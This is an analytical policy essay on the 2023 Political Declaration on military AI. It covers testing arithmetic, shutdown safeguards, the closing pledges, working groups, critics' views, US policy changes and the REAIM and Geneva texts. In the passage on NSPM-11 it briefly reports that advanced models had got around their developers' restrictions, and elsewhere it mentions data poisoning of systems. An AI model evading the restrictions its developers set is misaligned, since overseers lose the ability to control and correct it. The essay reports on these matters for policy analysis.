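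Some arithmetic shows what rigour costs. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real programme. Testers want to show that the ranking tool puts a protected building among its top targets in fewer than 1% of cases. They run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a clean run must have a probability of at most 5% when *p* is 0.01:

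0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials, or 473 if there is a single failure. To show a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995, about ten times as many as the original 299. A 1% limit is not a demanding standard for such a tool, because a system just below it could still misjudge nearly 100 cases in every 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred frames from one drone flight over one village are closer to a single trial than to 300. An armed group that learns how the tool works will look for the conditions in which it fails, so a clean record in ordinary conditions gives little protection against deliberate deception. According to Liang, the Senate committee's text would therefore require that systems work "against adaptive adversaries".

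The test result no longer applies if the tool moves to another district, because the 299 trials sampled only the old one. In the new district the schools may be larger, the roofs flatter and the intercepted calls in another dialect. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists worse performance in new environments among the structural risks of AI-enabled autonomous weapons. An updated model is also a different system statistically, so its count of clean trials starts at zero unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the behaviour in question. They rarely can with a large neural network. A tool held to the 0.1% standard and updated monthly would need 35,940 clean trials a year. Simulation makes that more feasible, but cases that engineers have already used to correct the model no longer count as fresh evidence.

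Some systems keep learning in the field, so they change without any update. For these systems, the February draft called for a monitoring process to ensure that critical safety features had not degraded. Under the November text, states should ensure that these features have not degraded, "through processes such as monitoring". This is one of the few places where the negotiators arguably made a measure stricter, because a state that monitored diligently but still let a safety feature degrade would have met the draft but not the final text.

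American legislators have tried to put the same idea into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), the bill on which the committee largely based its text, would require further testing when a system changes, and monitoring to detect when a new environment calls for more testing. But it would also treat each official verification as valid for three years and extend it to any "substantially similar variant". That is sensible for a radar, but two versions of a language model can look almost identical on paper and behave differently, so much would depend on who decides which variants are similar enough.

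Testing on this scale needs people and time, and both may be scarce. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two thirds, while the committee's text would make that office responsible for the new tests. The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show with relatively little work whether an old test result still holds. Some speakers at A Coruña wanted faster procurement to keep pace with AI, but Just Security objects that slow procedures exist partly to verify that equipment is fit for service. The White House memorandum also contains testing duties, with standard test methods due within 120 days, or early October 2026.

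### Measure J: safeguards and shutdown

No amount of testing brings the failure rate to zero. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), therefore aims to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures. Measure J does much the same for all military AI.

The February draft's most concrete engineering requirement dealt with unintended effects and shutdown. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, states should "design and engineer" their military AI so that it can detect and avoid unintended effects, and so that they can "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that misbehave. The draft also called for other safeguards against serious failures. Under the November text, states should implement "appropriate safeguards", such as the ability to respond to unintended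 behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Shutdown is now an example within an example, so a state could field a system that nobody can switch off and maintain that its other safeguards are appropriate.

The negotiators' new text leaves room for different safeguards in different systems. Payroll software that overpays soldiers needs a second check and a way to reverse payments more than it needs an emergency stop. The new text also covers all failures, not only "serious" ones. Steene and Jenks point out that a safeguard can operate during design as well as in operations. Some safeguards interrupt a single action and leave the system running. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center describes targeting aids that scan for passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites and can pause an engagement when they detect a risk.

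Switching a system off can also be dangerous. If a warship's automated defences unintentionally begin wasting interceptors on decoys during a missile attack, a crew that shuts them down may lose the ship, because people can't aim fast enough to replace them. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design and would tumble without their flight-control software, so the safe response to a software fault is to fall back on a simpler program. Steene and Jenks mention space rockets with AI-enabled monitoring and self-destruct systems, which react faster than a person watching a screen. Deactivating those systems in flight would remove a safeguard.

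These cases justify an exception to the draft's rule, but they may not justify dropping it. An inspector can check whether a system has a working off switch, while whether safeguards are "appropriate" is a matter of opinion. A requirement that every system have a tested way to reach a safe state would have allowed for the warship and the fighter and still given the inspector something to check.

Coons and Reed's bill keeps the firm rule but lists exceptions. It requires operators to retain a means to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". It exempts several categories from this and its other main requirements, including operator-supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The White House memorandum is closer to the November wording. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed",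 without mentioning shutdown.

Measure J also does not specify who should be able to shut a system down, which matters more when a company owns the model. In the United States, the memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a tool during an operation, and it helps with measure I, because officials who must approve a vendor's update can test it first. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault in its model could not withdraw it on its own, and forces might keep using the model until officials agreed or switched it off themselves.

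## How binding the measures are in practice (measure A and the closing pledges)

Measure A and the six pledges that close the Declaration concern what a government does after endorsing the text. Whether any army acts on measures B to J depends on them.

### Measure A: adopting the principles

Under measure A, states should ensure that their military organisations "adopt and implement these principles". Steene and Jenks take this to mean that political endorsement has to lead to work inside the defence establishment. A foreign minister's endorsement of the Declaration changes nothing for the office that buys a target-ranking tool, or for the analysts who use it, until someone rewrites their orders, manuals and contract terms.

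The February draft called on states to "adopt, publish, and implement principles" for their forces without specifying which principles, so a government could have written its own and made them as vague as it liked. The final text improves on this by referring to "these" principles, which ties states to the Declaration's own list. But the negotiators also deleted "publish", which would have let a journalist or a member of parliament at least check whether a document existed. A state can now meet measure A entirely through internal orders.

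### The closing pledges

The measures use "should", and the closing pledges use "will". The first pledge is to implement the measures, so states that make it are in effect promising to follow all ten recommendations. But diplomats usually reserve "shall" for treaties, so "will" does not suggest a legal obligation, and the pledge does not make the vague wording within each measure any more precise.

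The second pledge replaces the dropped duty to publish. States will make their commitment public and "release appropriate information" about how they implement the measures. The other pledges are to support "other appropriate efforts" towards responsible and lawful use, continue discussions among the endorsing states, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to the rest of the world.

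Only the second pledge would help an outsider check on the other five, and it sets no format, deadline or recipient for reports. Each government decides what information is appropriate to release. The Declaration has no inspectors, no complaints procedure and no penalty for a state that does nothing. A useful report could avoid revealing secrets by, for instance, naming the office that carries out legal reviews, or giving the number of systems that senior officials examined in a year and the number they sent back.

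No endorsing state appears to have published an account that goes through the measures. The closest thing is governments' replies to the UN Secretary-General's 2025 request for views on military AI. Austria reported that it and Germany had been "facilitating the sharing of best practices" under the Declaration, but did not describe those practices. Israel, a recent endorser, said it looked forward to joining future meetings. Canada, which had been leading part of the follow-up work, did not mention the Declaration.

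In its reply, Canada supports lawfulness, accountability, transparency, oversight and attention to automation bias. These cover much of the same ground as the measures, so its silence on them does not mean that it rejects their content. But the reply does not show which measures the Canadian forces have adopted. The UN had not asked for compliance reports, and only 31 states replied, according to Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin in the *SIPRI Yearbook 2026*.

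The United States has published more than most states, including Directive 3000.09 and an online Responsible AI Toolkit for officials. However, the directive predates the Declaration, and the toolkit implements Pentagon principles from 2020. Both are evidence that the United States already had policies of this kind, but they offer little evidence that endorsing the Declaration changed what any army does.

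### The Maryland meeting and its working groups

The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), an account by the research centre that co-hosted the meeting, reports that 161 representatives from 60 countries took part, some of them online. Of those countries, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were putting the measures into practice. Participants repeatedly discussed unintended bias, including the danger that biased data could lead a system to misidentify civilians.

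The participants set up three working groups. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* describes their subjects, which correspond to nine of the ten measures.

| Working group | Leaders | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H (defined uses), I (testing), J (safeguards) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E (care), F (auditability), G (training) |
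| Oversight | Austria, later with Germany | B (lawful use), C (senior oversight), D (bias) |

No group took on measure A, perhaps because the organisers saw adoption as the purpose of the whole exercise. But a group assigned to it would have been the natural one to draft a common reporting format.

The three groups were to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025. Their meetings were closed to everyone but governments. Mallory Stewart, then the State Department official in charge of arms control, saw this as an advantage because governments could discuss their difficulties with one another. But it also means outsiders can't judge the results. None of the groups appears to have published any guidance.

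The most substantial public document connected with them is by an outside scholar, Leah West, a law professor and former armoured officer. West (2024) wrote *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* to support Canada's leadership of the accountability group, and Canada's defence ministry partly funded the work. West starts from the fact that "appropriate care", the standard in measure E, is not a term in either IHL or international criminal law. West proposes that it should mean conscious decisions by commanders and operators about a particular system in a particular setting, based on how the system functions, their training on it, what they know of the target and surroundings, and the requirements of IHL.

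This gives measure E much more content than its wording does. West is also not surprised that negotiators left out both "meaningful human control", the phrase many treaty supporters prefer, and the American "appropriate human judgement", since states had argued over the two for years. West thinks measures E to G contain the core of both ideas, except that they don't specify where in the process a human must be.

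West then argues that existing law can hold people to account for what AI does in war. States answer for their armies, and commanders answer for their forces under the doctrine of command responsibility. West considers it fair to hold commanders liable only if they have predictable systems, trained personnel and discipline. The paper recommends that Canada write this into its military doctrine. It is not publicly known whether the working group accepted any of it.

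### Four views of the Declaration

Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, classifies the Declaration as a confidence-building measure. The term comes from the Cold War and refers to arrangements for sharing information so that rivals do not mistake an accident or an exercise for an attack. Kahn considers the Declaration the most comprehensive one states have agreed on for military AI because it covers every military use, unlike the UN talks on autonomous weapons and the agreements on civilian AI. Kahn worries that a system could perform flawlessly in tests and then fail in the field, where an adversary could mistake the failure for a deliberate act.

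Kahn's historical examples also differ from the Declaration in who took part and how specific the commitments were. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the 1975 Helsinki Final Act had states on both sides of the Cold War announce large military manoeuvres in advance. Like the Declaration, the Final Act was not a treaty, but it set a threshold of 25,000 troops and a notice period of 21 days, so other governments could tell when a state had failed to give notice. The Declaration contains nothing as specific, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

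Kahn's partial answer is that such measures also reduce risk by encouraging each state to make its own systems more reliable, and that they are meant to accumulate. That seems right, but it makes the Declaration more a safety guideline than a means of reassuring rivals. Kahn also wanted endorsing states to find a way to measure progress, which they do not appear to have done.

Depp judges the Declaration by whether it reaches governments that would otherwise behave differently. Talking only to those who already agree, Depp writes, "is simply writing down an existing norm". So Depp wanted American diplomats to court undecided states in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. They were to start with Norway and the Philippines, because allies that distrust autonomous systems might refuse to operate alongside American autonomous systems.

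One reply to Depp is that governments often fail to follow norms they agree with. A defence ministry may sincerely favour rigorous testing but employ nobody who can test a neural network. Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense after the Maryland meeting that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper" and that the work was about building states' ability to meet its standards. For Malawi or Liberia, such help could matter more than the endorsement. The reply is a good one as long as somebody provides that help.

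In *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), which the Arms Control Association issued the day the draft came out, Michael Klare calls the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but points out that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". The November revision did not change this.

In the Declaration's defense, parts of it restate binding law, as Schmitt noted of weapons reviews, and those duties apply whether or not the Declaration has penalties. Steene and Jenks call the text only a first step. States also sometimes keep non-binding promises to protect their reputations, but this works only if others can see a breach. Klare's objection may be too mild here, because with wording like "appropriate safeguards" and no duty to report in detail, critics would struggle to show that a state had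 violated most of the measures.

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that wants a treaty, also responded to the February draft, in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023). It complains that the draft prohibits nothing, not even weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or weapons that target human beings, and does not limit where, for how long or with how much force an autonomous weapon may operate. The campaign adds that the United States had already gone further at the UN, where its joint proposal with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea recognised that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited. It accuses the United States of resisting the momentum towards a treaty.

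The campaign's complaint about prohibitions is accurate and also applies to the final text. Measure B rules out unlawful uses, but no measure bans a type of weapon. Supporters of the Declaration would reply that a ban on certain weapons would not cover the ranking tool or most other military AI, so the two efforts address different subjects. The campaign is less fair when it faults the draft for neglecting reliability and traceability, since the draft included practices on testing and auditable methods.

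The claim that the Declaration competes with a treaty is harder to settle. The last closing pledge is "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere, but Austria's conduct is better evidence than this wording. Austria has sponsored the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and wants a legally binding instrument, yet it endorsed the Declaration and led a working group, and in its 2025 reply to the UN it presented the two as compatible. Endorsement evidently did not weaken Austria's support for a treaty, but the Declaration may still have given less committed governments something easier to sign.

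### US policy since 2025

The second plenary does not seem to have taken place. Vestner and Cleobury's February 2026 Just Security article, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, reports that the Declaration's process stopped with the change of US administration in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe the Declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done".

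However, the United States has probably stopped taking part without withdrawing its endorsement. Neither article mentions a withdrawal, and the Declaration has no procedure for one. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the UN's disarmament research institute, still cited the Declaration at a State Department web address in April 2026, which is weak evidence that the endorsement stands.

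This tests Klare's objection in practice. The fourth pledge, to "pursue continued discussions among the endorsing States", is one of the few commitments without a qualifier, yet the government that wrote the first draft seems to have abandoned it without visible consequences. Any other endorsing state could have called a meeting, but none appears to have done so.

The United States also changed its position at the UN. In late 2025 it voted against a resolution on military AI whose predecessor it had supported, arguing that the text could lead to "a global governance regime". The resolution passed in December by 167 votes to 5. The United States also voted against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, although it had supported the 2024 one. Israel opposed both resolutions in the same year that it told the UN it had endorsed the Declaration. None of these votes clearly breaks the third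 pledge, because a government can always argue that a resolution was not an "appropriate" effort.

US domestic policy is less consistent. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 would replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", and Just Security found that it mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The strategy permits "any lawful use" of AI, much the same standard as in the company agreements of May, and falls short of measure H (defined uses) for the same reason as those agreements.

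The presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, is closer to the Declaration. It replaced a Biden memorandum of October 2024, and its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it as a turn towards caution and quotes its demand for "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation. Klare attributes the change partly to advanced models that had got around their developers' restrictions and partly to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

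Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports Michael Horowitz's view that the memorandum assigns responsibility for AI through the chain of command in much the same way as Biden-era policy did. It also finds that the earlier policy relied more on civilian testing bodies and on developing international norms, while the new one puts assurance into contracts and military systems. Horowitz's view deserves some weight because he served in the Pentagon under Biden and has no obvious reason to flatter the new administration. However, his view concerns the memorandum's text, and he has doubts about how the administration will implement it.

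The United States may be following several of the measures while neglecting the pledges. It still has rules on testing and responsibility within the chain of command, but it no longer discusses them with the other endorsing states. Outsiders may also learn less about them, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

### What the A Coruña and Geneva texts add

Just Security hoped that the REAIM summits could take over the Declaration's practical work. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome document, but the United States and China did not. About sixty countries had endorsed the document from each of the two previous summits. The Declaration is dormant but has more supporters than the latest document from the active REAIM process. RSIS (2026), a Singapore think tank, asked who would host a fourth summit if states wanted one.

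REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the A Coruña document, is no more binding than the Declaration, but it is more specific in places. It calls for audit trails "across the life cycle", with mechanisms for reporting incidents. These would extend to use, which measure F does not cover. The document also addresses data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data that a system learns from or relies on, while the Declaration refers only to "security" in general. In the version from Spain's Foreign Ministry, states should ensure accountability through doctrine and, where relevant, rules of engagement. This extends to the use of AI in operations, which measure C leaves out.

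A Coruña's reporting commitment improves little on the Declaration's. A Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn describes a commitment to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", which leaves governments about as much discretion as the Declaration's phrase "appropriate information". The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. A promise does little to relieve that fear if nobody can check whether it is kept.

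The UN experts in Geneva have been drafting a stricter text that covers only autonomous weapons. Palayer and Bruun describe growing support there for a two-tier structure that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL and restrict all others. The draft under discussion at the end of 2025 also included "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a phrase that most states supported. It would restore, for autonomous weapons, roughly what the Declaration's negotiators removed from measure E. States disagreed on whether IHL already requires such control, as Austria and Pakistan held, or whether it is only a useful way to comply, as the United States held.

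A text like this would meet part of Stop Killer Robots' objection because it would contain prohibitions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, heise online's report on the A Coruña summit, a spokesperson for the campaign called new international law on autonomous weapons "definitely feasible" and wanted the UN to build on the experts' work. A law on autonomous weapons would still not cover the ranking tool.

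The experts also work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the draft, but did not say whether it should be legally binding. Other states thought existing law was sufficient. The group's mandate ran until the end of 2026, and the review conference scheduled for that November was to decide whether to give the group another.
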